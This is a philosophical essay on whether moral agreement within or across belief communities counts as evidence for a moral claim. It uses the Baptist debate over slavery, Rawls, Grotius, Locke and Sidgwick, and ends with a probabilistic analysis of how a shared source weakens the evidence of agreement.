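# Whether moral consensus among belief communities can confirm or refute a moral claim

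## What it would mean for consensus to confirm or refute a moral claim

Moral consensus is agreement on a moral claim by all or nearly all members of a community, or by all or nearly all communities. People often treat it as evidence. A believer defends a rule by saying that the whole church has always held it. A critic points to something monstrous that the whole church once approved and concludes that its teaching deserves no trust. Both assume that an outsider can learn something from a group's agreement, either about right and wrong or about the group's teaching, but it is not obvious when this is true.

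Slavery illustrates the difficulty, because Baptists have used the Bible both to defend it and to condemn it. In 1822 the minister Richard Furman wrote to the governor of South Carolina on behalf of the state's Baptists. His *Exposition of The Views of the Baptists, Relative to the Coloured Population* held that "the right of holding slaves is clearly established by the Holy Scriptures". Furman cited Leviticus, which lets the Israelites buy slaves from other nations and leave them to their children, and the letters of Paul, which tell slaves to honour their masters and do not tell masters to free them. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution On Racial Reconciliation*, adopted in Atlanta in 1995, quotes Genesis, Acts and Galatians in repudiating slavery as a historic evil. It also admits that many of the denomination's forebears defended slavery.

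Hardly anyone, Baptist or not, defends slavery now. Furman's Baptists agreed that slavery was permitted, and they were devout and had searched their scriptures on the question. If today's agreement counts as evidence that slavery was wrong, we need to explain why theirs did not count as evidence that it was morally permitted.

Furman's consensus in defense of slavery was mistaken, but saying so doesn't explain how to tell good agreements from bad ones. Anyone who sorts them by checking whether they reached the right answer must already know the right answer, and then has no use for the agreement. A Charleston slaveholder who applied the same test in 1822 would have dismissed the abolitionists' agreement. A useful test has to identify some difference between the two agreements that a person could notice before deciding whether slavery is wrong. It is also possible that Furman's consensus was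 evidence for his view, but very weak evidence.

### Whose agreement it is

A belief community is a group, such as a church, a legal school or a philosophical movement, whose members share a doctrine and take moral guidance from it. Its doctrine consists of the teachings, texts and authorities it accepts. For Furman's Baptists, this meant above all the Bible, together with a tradition of interpreting it.

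Philosophers of science disagree about how close to unanimous a group must be to have a consensus, a dispute Miller reviews in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Aviezer Tucker requires that no experts dissent. Miller thinks that any large enough community will contain a few dissenters, and that a consensus exists once institutions have adopted one view and the other has become marginal. For example, there is a scientific consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a handful of scientists deny it. The phrase "all or nearly all" follows Miller here, though his test works less well for churches than for scientific communities, since a church can marginalize dissenters for reasons unrelated to the merits of their views.

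It also matters who speaks for the group. According to Furman University, Furman wrote after the discovery of an alleged slave revolt around Charleston, to assure the state that its Baptists supported slavery. His letter is good evidence of what the convention was willing to put on record at a frightening moment. It is weaker evidence of what each Baptist believed, because it was not a survey and enslaved Baptists had no part in it.

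Agreement within one belief community differs from agreement across several. Members of a single church read the same texts and hear the same teachers, and people who cannot accept the teaching tend to leave, so agreement among ten thousand members may reflect only one reading of Leviticus. The proslavery consensus was local in this way. It never included all Christians, let alone all people. The minister Alexander McLeod preached that buying, holding or selling slaves is immoral, citing Paul's first letter to Timothy, which classes "man stealers" with the lawless. Furman used the same letter to defend slavery.

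Agreement across communities seems more impressive, because their doctrines differ and so they cannot all simply be obeying one book. Tucker holds that shared knowledge best explains a consensus when nobody coerced it, the group is large, and its members have no common interest, ideology or bias that would explain it instead. Miller objects that even then the agreement may be a coincidence, because people are subject to many influences on many questions and will happen to agree on some of them. His example is that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic points of doctrine and yet all reject homosexuality, which in his view is no reason to credit them with knowledge. Tucker has replied to the objection, and the example is perhaps not the best one for Miller's purpose. These religions may well have inherited similar ideas about family and sex from the societies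 where they developed. If so, their agreement has a common source rather than being a coincidence. A common source is a text, teacher, interest or inherited bias that leads several communities to the same verdict. Such agreement fails Tucker's conditions, so on either account the number of communities that agree is not enough to confirm a claim.

### What they agree on

A consensus also has a depth. People may agree on a broad principle and on nothing that follows from it.

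Furman's opponents cited the golden rule against him, that we should do to others as we would have them do to us. He accepted the rule but answered that a person's wishes set the standard only when they show "a due regard to justice, propriety and the general good". The rule therefore required only that a master treat his slaves as he could consistently wish to be treated if he were a slave and were to remain one. Slaveholders and abolitionists thus both accepted the golden rule, but their agreement did not settle whether slavery was wrong.

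Something similar is true of the present rejection of slavery, though the gap is narrower. In March 2026 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution that declared the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity. UN News' *UN resolution urges reparations for slavery's 'historical wrongs'* (2026) reports that 123 states voted for it, 3 voted against (Argentina, Israel and the United States) and 52 abstained. These figures do not show that 55 governments are unsure about slavery. The United States objected because it does not recognise a legal right to reparations for wrongs that international law did not forbid when they took place. Britain abstained, but its representative Kariuki repeated in *UK Explanation of Vote* that slavery and the slave trade were abhorrent. The states agree that slavery was wrong but disagree about whether it was the gravest of all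 crimes and what anyone owes for it now.

Agreement supports the claim that people actually agree on, and it supports a further claim only to the extent that the first claim settles the second. The same applies to disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If the societies live under different conditions, both verdicts might follow from a more basic principle that they all hold, and their disagreement would be less fundamental than it seems.

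An agreement can also lack depth because its members don't share reasons for it. Steve Fuller, whose distinction Miller reports, calls a consensus essential when the members reach it by shared standards of evidence and relevance, and accidental when each person holds the belief for his own reasons, like strangers answering a pollster. Fuller thinks only the essential kind is a real consensus, partly because people in a poll may understand the question differently. When consensus is used as evidence, shared standards make it more likely that everyone means the same thing by "slavery is wrong", but they also make it more likely that a fault in the standards will mislead everyone at once.

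### Confirming and proving

Evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable. A wet umbrella in the hall confirms that it is raining but does not prove it, since somebody may have rinsed the umbrella. Looking out of the window comes much closer to proof. Evidence disconfirms a claim if it makes the claim less probable, and refutes it if it shows that the claim is false. A shopping list with "milk" on it disconfirms the claim that there is milk in the fridge, while opening the fridge and finding none refutes it.

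Much of the bad reputation of appeals to consensus comes from confusing proof with evidence. Logic textbooks list the appeal to the crowd as a fallacy, and it is one when offered as proof. If everyone thinks killing babies is wrong, it does not follow that killing babies is wrong. But a philosopher discussing this example on the website AskPhilosophers pointed out that the consensus might still be evidence for the claim. Whether it is depends on how much more likely the agreement would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is measured by the likelihood ratio.

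Agreement alone will hardly ever refute a moral claim, since a crowd can always be wrong, but it can refute other kinds of claims. For example, Furman's letter is enough to refute the historical claim that no sincere reader of the Bible ever defended slavery.

### Three claims that an agreement may support

Furman did not stop at saying what the Bible permits. Having shown, as he thought, that scripture justifies slaveholding, he declared that "its morality is also proved; for the Divine Law never sanctions immoral actions". That is a short argument with a reading of the doctrine as one premise, trust in the doctrine as the other, and a moral verdict as the conclusion. When a belief community agrees on a moral question, its agreement may bear on any of the three:

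- the moral claim itself (slaveholding is permissible);
- the claim that the doctrine teaches it (the Bible, properly read, permits slaveholding);
- the claim that the doctrine is true, or is at least a good moral guide.

Furman's conclusion follows from his premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The Baptists of 1995 kept their trust in scripture and in effect rejected his reading of it. A secular critic may think Furman read the Bible accurately and reject the premise that scripture can be trusted.

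The same agreement can be much stronger evidence for one of these claims than for another. Jehovah's Witnesses agree, almost to a person, that it is wrong to accept a blood transfusion. This agreement is about as good as evidence gets that their doctrine forbids transfusions. The Witnesses study the teaching closely, some of them have died for it, and their shared refusal would be very hard to explain if the doctrine contained nothing about blood. But the agreement is weak evidence that transfusions are in fact wrong, because as long as the doctrine forbade them, the Witnesses would refuse them even if they were morally innocent.

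This will not trouble a Witness, and it need not. Someone who already has good reason to trust the doctrine can pass from "the doctrine forbids it" to "it is wrong", as Furman did. But that conclusion rests on the trust, and the agreement only helps to establish what the doctrine says. Sometimes agreement does not establish even that. Furman's Baptists lived in a slaveholding society and had strong motives to find support for slavery in the Bible, while McLeod read the same text and found the opposite. The Baptists' unanimity is much weaker evidence of what the Bible says than the Witnesses' unanimity is of what their own doctrine says.

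Testing a community's doctrine by its moral record requires reasoning in the other direction, from a moral claim established on other grounds to the doctrine. Members' agreement with one of the doctrine's moral teachings is almost no evidence that the doctrine is sound, because they already accept the doctrine. If slavery was wrong, a community's early condemnation of it, when its neighbours did not condemn it, counts somewhat in favour of its doctrine, while a community's defence of slavery counts somewhat against its doctrine. The same agreement cannot be used both to establish the moral claim and to support the doctrine. For example, it would be circular to cite the churches' present condemnation of slavery as proof that it was wrong and then credit the churches for getting it right.

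### Agreement that makes rules legitimate

Political philosophers often use consensus for purposes that have little to do with evidence. The best-known case is John Rawls's overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) starts from the fact that citizens of a free society hold opposed religious and philosophical doctrines, and will continue to unless the state suppresses all but one. He asks how these citizens can live under common institutions that each has reason to support. He answers that their doctrines may overlap on a political conception of justice, a set of principles for society's main institutions only. In his model case, one citizen supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, another because he follows Kant or Mill, and a third because the political values seem weighty enough by themselves.

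Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves its interests. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century sometimes tolerated each other on those terms, and each would have stopped once it became strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, the parties support the principles on moral grounds and would continue to do so if their own side came to dominate. Equal civil liberties are then no longer subject to a vote, and neither is the return of slavery or serfdom.

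Rawls declined to treat such an agreement as a sufficient reason to think the conception true, "or at any rate highly probable". He wrote that this step is unnecessary and might interfere with the practical aim, so each citizen may decide whether to take it in light of his or her own doctrine. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as fairness*, explains what the agreement is for. Political power is coercive, and in a democracy it belongs to all citizens equally, so its basic rules need a justification that appeals to each citizen's reason. It would be unreasonable to impose on everyone the doctrine that there is no salvation outside the church, and one can say so without saying that the doctrine is false. Estlund (1998), in *Insularity of the Reasonable*, summarizes the principle that a doctrine's truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for its use in political justification.

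So an agreement can meet all of Rawls's requirements without settling whether the agreed claim is true. A moral claim can also be true without consensus, as the abolitionist's claim was in 1822 when there was no consensus for it in South Carolina.

In Rawls's model case, communities with different religious and philosophical doctrines agree on the same political principles. Rawls left it to citizens to judge whether those principles are true, and his account gives a reason for caution about inferring their truth from the agreement. He expects citizens to grow up under shared institutions, come to value the principles, and then, if they notice a conflict, quite possibly revise their doctrines to fit. Where that has happened, the doctrines came to agree because of the shared institutions, not by arriving at the principles separately.

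### Realism and relativism

Talking about evidence for a moral claim assumes that there is something for the claim to be right or wrong about. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this version of realism robust. The encyclopedia's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes a more basic view, that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them succeed, and treats independence as an addition to it. If realism is correct, a whole community, or even everyone alive, can agree about slavery and be wrong.

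Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes this view from the observation that societies disagree a great deal. If relativism is correct, Furman and the Baptists of 1995 may both have been right, each by the standards of their own time.

The argument assumes moral realism until the section "What consensus can show on different views of moral truth". For a relativist, a community's agreement may be part of what makes a moral claim true for that community, which would change the question of how well agreement indicates the truth.

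## The argument from universal agreement, from Cicero to Sidgwick

The oldest argument for trusting moral agreement appeals to all peoples, not to the members of one church. Philosophers call it the argument from common consent, or from the *consensus gentium*, Latin for the agreement of the nations. According to *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, they used it mostly to defend belief in God and in the immortality of the soul. But the sixteenth-century theologian Richard Hooker also used it in ethics, to support his view that certain moral principles are immediately evident as binding. The moral version goes like this:

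1. All peoples accept some moral rule, for example that one should be grateful for a kindness.
2. An effect that occurs everywhere must have a cause that operates everywhere.
3. The likeliest such cause is reason, which all people share and which lets them see that the rule is true.

So the rule is probably true. One could question the second premise, since different peoples might reach the same rule from different local causes, the sort of coincidence Miller had in mind. But most critics have attacked the first or third premise.

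### Cicero's version

Cicero, in *On the Laws (De Legibus)*, a dialogue from the first century BC, tries to persuade his brother Quintus and his friend Atticus that right comes from nature, not opinion. He asks what nation does not love kindness and gratitude, and what nation does not hate the cruel and the ungrateful. He explains this agreement by saying that all human beings have reason and that nature has stamped the same rudimentary ideas on every mind. People live badly, he says, because bad habits have put out the sparks that nature gave them.

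Cicero did not trust every agreement. He thought it very foolish to believe that whatever a people has approved in its laws is just. Even if all the Athenians had delighted in the laws of their tyrants, he says, those laws would not have been just. He also describes mistakes that the whole human race makes. Pleasure captivates everyone because it resembles a natural good, and people everywhere mistake it for something wholesome. This poses a problem for the third premise, because if human nature can produce universal errors as well as universal insights, we cannot tell from agreement alone whether a shared belief is an error or an insight.

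Cicero could reply that reason comes from the gods and so deserves trust. Early in the dialogue he gets Atticus to grant that the gods govern all of nature, although Atticus belonged to the Epicurean school, which denied it. Given that premise, it seems much safer to infer that whatever reason leads everyone to believe is true. John Stuart Mill later complained that the argument from universal agreement for God's existence depends on a similar assumption. *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God* reports that Mill saw no way to infer a belief's truth from its being instinctive, except by assuming that God made the human mind and would not deceive it. That assumption begs the question in an argument for God's existence. It doesn't in ethics, but Cicero's argument will persuade only those who already accept much of his theology.

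### Grotius and the more civilized nations

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave the argument its best-known form in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He defined the law of nature as a dictate of right reason showing that an act is morally base or necessary according to whether it disagrees or agrees with a rational nature. He described two ways to prove that something belongs to this law. The *a priori* proof shows that the thing agrees with a rational and social nature. The *a posteriori* proof, which he called the more popular one, infers that it belongs to the law from the fact that all nations, "or at least the more civilized", accept it. He reasoned that a general effect must have a general cause, and he could think of hardly any cause for so general an opinion except the common sense of mankind.

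Grotius claimed only probability for the second proof, so in the terms used here he thought that common consent confirms a moral rule but does not establish it. In the book's preliminary discourse, *Concerning the Certainty of Right in General*, he also warns that philosophers, historians, poets and orators bend what they write to suit their sect, their subject or their cause. He gave weight instead to claims that many writers from different times and places affirmed.

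Even then he saw two possible explanations. The writers may have drawn a correct inference from the principles of nature, in which case their agreement reveals the law of nature. Or the nations may have adopted a common practice by choice, in which case their agreement reveals what he called the law of nations. Grotius says the testimonies don't show which, because writers use the two terms interchangeably, so one has to look at the rule. If it does not follow from principles that are certain, yet people observe it everywhere, it must have come from free choice. The *a posteriori* proof therefore cannot stand alone. To know that an agreement reveals natural law, we must first check whether the rule follows from the principles of nature, which is most of what the *a priori* proof requires.

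The restriction to civilized nations causes a worse problem. Grotius defends it with an old comparison to honey, which is still sweet even if it does not taste sweet to a sick man. The comparison works for honey because we can tell from the man's fever that he is sick, without first settling how honey tastes. For it to work in ethics, there must be some sign of a disordered moral sense other than disagreement with us. If "civilized" just means "observes the law of nature", the argument is circular, since the civilized nations will agree on natural law by definition. If it means having cities, writing and courts, the argument is no longer circular, but it is unclear why such nations should be better judges of right and wrong.

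### Slavery in the law of nations

Roman lawyers had supplied a hard case for this argument more than a thousand years before Grotius. In the *Digest*, a collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, the jurist Gaius defines the law of nations as the law that natural reason establishes among all human beings and that all peoples observe. This definition comes very close to the argument from common consent. But the *Digest* (1.5.4) also quotes another jurist, Florentinus, who defines slavery as an institution of the law of nations that puts one person under the ownership of another, contrary to nature.

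An interest common to all societies can explain why they share a rule, whether or not the rule is just. Slavery is an example. The peoples the Romans knew kept slaves, and their laws allowed it. If the most likely cause of such a general practice is that reason has grasped a truth, then slavery was probably just, but Florentinus did not draw that conclusion. An obvious alternative explanation is that war was everywhere and victors stood to gain from their captives' labour. Florentinus himself derived the Latin word for slaves, *servi*, from the generals' habit of saving (*servare*) prisoners for sale instead of killing them.

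A defender of the argument might answer that the nations shared the practice of owning slaves, not the judgement that it was right, and that nobody had asked the slaves for their judgement. Grotius's distinction gives a second answer, since he could assign slavery to the law of nations and deny that we could learn anything about nature from it. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on already having some ground, apart from the agreement, for thinking that slavery is against nature. Without such a ground, a Roman relying on the agreement would have reached the wrong conclusion about slavery.

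### Hobbes and Pufendorf

Hobbes rejected the method altogether in *De Cive* (1642). He argued that we cannot show that an act breaks the law of nature by pointing out that the wisest and most learned nations condemn it, because nobody has told us who is to judge the wisdom and learning of nations. He also argued that the law of nature cannot be whatever all mankind consents to, because then only children and fools could break it. Anyone else who broke it would be withdrawing the consent that made it a law.

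The second reply does not refute Grotius, who defined natural law as a dictate of right reason, as Hobbes goes on to do, and treated consent only as a sign of it. A person can also break a rule while accepting it. Cicero had observed that even the boldest criminal either denies the deed or invents some justification for it, which he would be unlikely to do if he rejected the rule.

Hobbes's account of how people come to agree is more damaging. He says they condemn in others what they approve in themselves, praise in public what they despise in private, and take their opinions from hearsay. When they agree, it is more often from hatred, fear, hope or love than from reasoning. If he is right, the third premise fails, because the general cause of the general opinion is passion and imitation. Defenders of the common consent argument for God's existence met the same objection. G. H. Joyce, whose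 version *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God* sets out at length, argued that if nearly all mankind were mistaken about God, human reason would be untrustworthy and we would have to give up looking for truth. But this follows only if people reached the belief by reasoning. If most of them picked it up from their parents, its falsehood would not be evidence against reason.

Samuel Pufendorf, the Saxon jurist who did most to systematize natural law after Grotius, sided with Hobbes. His *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672) devotes three sections to the thesis that the law of nature "is not grounded on the Consent of Nations". He complained that even a good proof from consent does not explain why the law of nature commands what it does. He also pressed the point about civilization, arguing that no nation will admit to being barbarous and none has the standing to judge the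 others by its own customs. He rejected Grotius's other use of agreement too, as the source of a binding law of nations separate from the law of nature. *The Law of Nations* (2022) explains that Pufendorf thought law is the command of a superior, and sovereign states have no superior, so their agreements could not create such a law. On slavery, this view is harsher than Grotius's, because the fact that all nations permitted it would neither show that it was right nor give it the force of law.

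### What Locke's examples refute

John Locke attacked the first premise. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690, book 1, chapter 3), he listed peoples who broke one supposedly universal rule after another without remorse. Whole nations, some of them among the most civilized, had left unwanted infants in the fields to die. The Mingrelians, a Christian people in what is now western Georgia, were said to bury children alive without scruple. In one part of Asia, families carried the hopelessly sick outside and left them exposed to the weather. Locke concluded that almost every moral rule has been slighted or condemned by some society. The exceptions, he wrote, are the rules a society needs to hold together, and people commonly ignore even those when dealing with outsiders.

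He took these stories from historians and travellers, and some of them are probably exaggerated or false. But the Greeks and Romans did openly practise the exposure of infants, which is a further problem for Grotius because he certainly counted them among the civilized nations.

Locke foresaw the reply that people may break a rule they know. He accepted that individuals do this, often hiding what they do or feeling ashamed of it. But he could not believe that a whole nation would publicly reject a rule that every member certainly knew to be a law.

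His target was the doctrine that moral principles are innate, or imprinted on the mind from the start, and the examples are strong evidence against it. Its defenders could reply that the principles are present but obscured by corruption, as Cicero said of his sparks. Later writers argued the same way about belief in God. *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God* points out that someone who maintains that all people have the belief, however they actually respond, no longer has an empirical premise to argue from.

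The examples do not show that there is no moral truth, or that people cannot discover it. Locke says so himself in the same chapter, where he distinguishes an innate law from a law of nature that we may not know but can learn by using our faculties properly. Pythagoras's theorem is true and discoverable, although most people who have ever lived did not know it. Locke also argued that universal agreement would not prove innateness, since everyone has the idea of the sun and nobody was born with it. This leaves room for a modest version of the argument from consent, because people have that idea because the sun is there to see. A belief can therefore be universal because it is true, without being innate. Locke's catalogue doesn't show whether any moral belief is like that.

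Requiring agreement from nearly every society leaves fewer moral rules for consensus to confirm. If the only rules left are those a society needs to survive, we can explain their acceptance by their usefulness. Locke noted that even thieves keep faith with one another, because their gang would fall apart otherwise.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill observes that someone who distrusts his own judgement usually relies on that of "the world", by which he means the part of it he knows, such as his party, sect, church or class. It never bothers him that the causes which made him a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The churchman may still be right, but he would have been just as confident, and surrounded by just as much agreement, if he had been born into a different doctrine. Because that agreement would have formed whether or not the doctrine was true, it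 gives him little reason to think the doctrine is true. How far this weakens agreement in general depends on how independently people came to their beliefs, which is also central to Thomas Kelly's modern analysis of common consent.

### Sidgwick's four conditions

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a more modest version of the argument in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He set four conditions for relying on a moral proposition that seems self-evident, meaning one that seems true on reflection without support from anything else. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. It must be consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident. And it must not be denied by anyone whose judgement we have as much reason to trust as our own.

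The second condition deals with much of what troubled Hobbes and Mill. Sidgwick warns that we can mistake strong feelings, or opinions we have merely heard often, for intuitions. His example is etiquette. A well-bred person sees at a glance what is polite, and this feels exactly like seeing what is right, yet on reflection the only authority behind it is the custom of polite society. We easily spot such rules in the morals of other countries, and Sidgwick thinks we should suspect that our own code contains some too.

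The fourth condition gives agreement a new role. Truth is the same for all minds, so if you deny what I affirm, one of us is mistaken. If I have no more reason to suspect the mistake in you than in myself, comparing our judgements makes me neutral for the time being. I may still feel the pull of my own view whenever I think about it, but I no longer have anything like scientific certainty. Agreement alone does not give me that certainty either. Someone who accepts a proposition only because everyone else does has not seen that it is true, so for him it is neither self-evident nor demonstrated.

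Suppose two surveyors measure a field. If both report forty acres, the owner has good reason to believe them, though he hasn't measured anything and couldn't show anyone why the figure is right. If one reports forty and the other forty-three, and they are equally competent, neither can be certain until they have found the error. Sidgwick accordingly calls the absence of disagreement an "indispensable negative condition" of certainty, meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient.

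He then tested the maxims of ordinary morality and found that most of them fail. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that people ought to keep their promises. But people disagree about whether you are still bound if circumstances have changed drastically since you made the promise, if the person you made it to has died and cannot release you, or if keeping it would now hurt the person it was meant to help. We can write exceptions into the rule until it covers every case, but each exception loses some of the people who accepted the original, and nobody finds the resulting long rule self-evident. The maxim had universal assent only as long as it was vague. Similarly, Furman and his opponents could all accept the golden rule because it left open what they disagreed about.

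Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, thinks that this test was unfair. Some of the trouble with promises arises when they conflict with other duties, and the philosopher W. D. Ross later showed how to describe such cases without adding exceptions. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across the victims of an accident, you should stop and help. The promise still counts for something, which is why you should feel some compunction and may owe your friend something to make up for it. In Ross's terms, the duty to keep promises is *prima facie*, meaning that it holds other things being equal and a stronger duty can outweigh it. So people may agree on a fairly clear claim, that having promised always counts in favour of doing the thing. Hurka admits that people can still disagree about whether a promise with unspoken conditions binds at all once the conditions fail,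 and he regards that as a serious objection to the claim that the duty is self-evident.

Hurka's other criticism concerns consensus directly. Sidgwick rejected the common maxims partly because agreement on them broke down, and he put forward principles of his own, including one that requires each of us to regard anyone else's good as much as our own. To show that others accepted these principles, he cited two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant. Hurka asks how the opinions of two people can be a serious test of agreement. Kant also offers poor support, because he accepted a duty of benevolence only in a weaker form that never permits lying or killing for the greater good. Sidgwick also claimed that a plain man would agree that it is wrong to pursue his own happiness if this sacrifices someone else's greater happiness. He had no survey to support this, and Hurka finds it very doubtful.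 Sidgwick's principles seem to keep wide agreement only in a weak form, which is the same problem he found with the duty to keep promises.

Sidgwick's defenders can answer that his condition applies only when the person who disagrees seems no more likely to be mistaken than I am, however many people disagree. In modern terms, the denial must come from an epistemic peer, someone whose evidence and judgement on the question are as good as mine. Most people who reject strict impartiality love their own families and have never had to think systematically about strangers, and Sidgwick could regard both facts as likely to distort their judgement. He also said that the premises of an inquiry need only approximately meet the four conditions.

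I think this answer succeeds as a reading of Sidgwick, but it brings back the problem Grotius had with civilized nations, because we now need to know who counts as a peer. If the plain man is not a peer because he loves his children too much to be impartial, someone who thinks parents owe more to their own children will say that Sidgwick has mistaken moral insight for bias. The appeal to peers helps only if we can identify them by something other than their answer to the disputed question.

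### Taking a moral view on someone else's word

Sidgwick remarks that general consent is practically the only evidence most people can rely on for their most important beliefs. Even scientists accept most of science because they believe other experts have examined the evidence and do not seriously disagree about it. Many philosophers think ethics is different, and that there is something wrong with holding a moral view only because others hold it.

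Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and has lately realized that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, because she cannot explain why it is wrong or work out what follows for leather or eggs. Hills argues that we have strong reasons to seek this understanding, since acting well involves acting for the right reasons, so we should not simply defer to others.

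This seems right about Eleanor, who has time to think and nothing to stop her. It seems less right about a divorcing father who knows he cannot judge fairly what he owes his wife, and who would do better to accept his sensible friends' judgement. In either case, Hills objects to relying on other people's judgement, but this objection does not make their judgement weaker evidence. A moral consensus can make a claim more probable for someone who does not understand why it is true.

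Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why deferring to others on moral questions should seem strange. If there are moral facts, as realists believe, some people presumably know more of them than others, and relying on those people should be no odder than relying on a doctor. One explanation McGrath has explored is that we have no independent way to check who the moral experts are. We can test a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology, by waiting to see the weather, but to test a moral adviser we have to compare the advice with our own moral opinions, which are what we wanted help with. Anyone who wants to rely on the agreement of a church or a nation because of its good moral record faces the same difficulty. This does not make the agreement worthless, because a person may be confident about some moral questions and use them to judge who is reliable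 on others.

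## How much agreement is worth when communities share a source

Suppose someone checks the verdicts of various communities against the moral judgements she is surest of, and finds that each community is right somewhat more often than not. She then learns that ten of them endorse a claim she is unsure about. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how they came to agree, and probability theory shows how large the difference can be.

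The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a community endorses true claims 60% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, its endorsement has a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. We multiply this ratio by the odds we gave the claim beforehand to get the new odds. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. Someone who began at 1 to 9, or 10%, moves to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

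### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem that seems to make agreement strong evidence. As Dietrich and List (2004) state it in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, if jurors vote independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a jury of three and about 98% in a jury of 101. Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not*, compares the jurors to coins that each land heads slightly more often than tails. One toss is unreliable, but if you toss enough of these coins, most will almost certainly land heads.

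Jurors are independent here if, given whether the claim is true, one juror's verdict does not change the probability of another's. Independent jurors still tend to agree. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, just because they are both good at the task.

The theorem works in reverse if the jurors are right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, and a larger jury does even worse. This could easily happen in ethics. If everyone profits from a practice, each person may be more likely than not to misjudge it, and asking more people then makes the majority less trustworthy. If we knew that a group was usually wrong, we could still learn from it by believing the opposite, but often we don't know. If it is equally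 likely that a group's members are each right 40% of the time or each right 60% of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, however many of them there are.

The theorem also implies that, for jurors of a given reliability, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin of the vote. If each juror is right with probability *p*, and *v* out of *n* jurors vote for a claim, the likelihood ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power 2*v* − *n*, which is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. A vote of eight to two therefore gives exactly as much evidence as six to nothing, or 53 to 47.

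### Ten communities and one possible source

Suppose ten communities would each endorse a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the communities judge independently and all endorse the claim, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7. Someone who began at even odds should be about 98% confident that the claim is true.

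Suppose instead that all ten communities follow one source, such as a revered book or a founding teacher, and that the source is only as reliable as a single community. Then they will agree with each other no matter what the source teaches. Their agreement has a ratio of 1.5, the same as the source's verdict alone, so nine of the ten endorsements add no evidence.

We usually cannot be sure which of these has happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten follow one source and a 90% chance that they judge independently. One might expect the ratio to stay fairly near 57.7, but it falls to about 1.63. Ten independent communities would hardly ever be unanimous. They would all endorse a true claim about six times in a thousand, and a false one about once in ten thousand. Communities that follow one source are always unanimous, and they all endorse the claim 60% of the time if it is true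 and 40% if it is false. The probability of ten endorsements is therefore

- if the claim is true, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.0654;
- if the claim is false, 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0401.

Both figures are due almost entirely to the possibility that the communities share a source. Someone who began at even odds on the claim and thought a shared source only 10% likely should, after seeing the unanimous verdict, be about 95% confident that the communities share one.

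| What we learn | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agree, and are certainly independent | 57.7 | 98% |
| All ten agree, with a 1% chance of a common source | 2.9 | 74% |
| All ten agree, with a 10% chance of a common source | 1.63 | 62% |
| All ten agree, and certainly follow one source | 1.5 | 60% |
| Eight endorse the claim and two reject it | 11.4 | 92% |

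The result in the last row is the same whether the chance of a common source was 1% or 10%. In this model, communities that follow one source never disagree, so if two of the ten dissent, all ten must have judged independently. Each dissent cancels one endorsement, which leaves six net endorsements and a ratio of 1.5 to the sixth power. Unanimity is stronger evidence than an eight-to-two split only if the chance of a common source is below about 1 in 800.

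### What changes if the assumptions change

The figures depend on several simplifications. We assume that the communities are equally reliable, and that either all of them copy the source perfectly or none of them does. We also assume that the source is no more reliable than a single community, that it is as likely to exist if the claim is false as if it is true, and that we hear every community's verdict.

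Perfect copying is the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose instead that when there is a shared source, each community repeats the source's verdict only 90% of the time. Two dissenters then no longer rule out a shared source. With a 10% chance of a source, the ratio for the eight-to-two split drops from 11.4 to about 7, and the ratio for unanimity rises slightly, to about 1.9. The split is still much better evidence than unanimity, but by a smaller margin.

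Agreement is worth much more when the shared source is more reliable. If there is a 10% chance that the communities share a source, and that source is right nine times in ten, their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of about 9.5. Almost all of that comes from the quality of the source, so the number of communities that follow it gives no reassurance to anyone who doubts it. If the ten communities belong to three traditions, each with its own source, their agreement is worth three verdicts, a ratio of about 3.4. For actual cultures, the number of separate traditions is a historical question.

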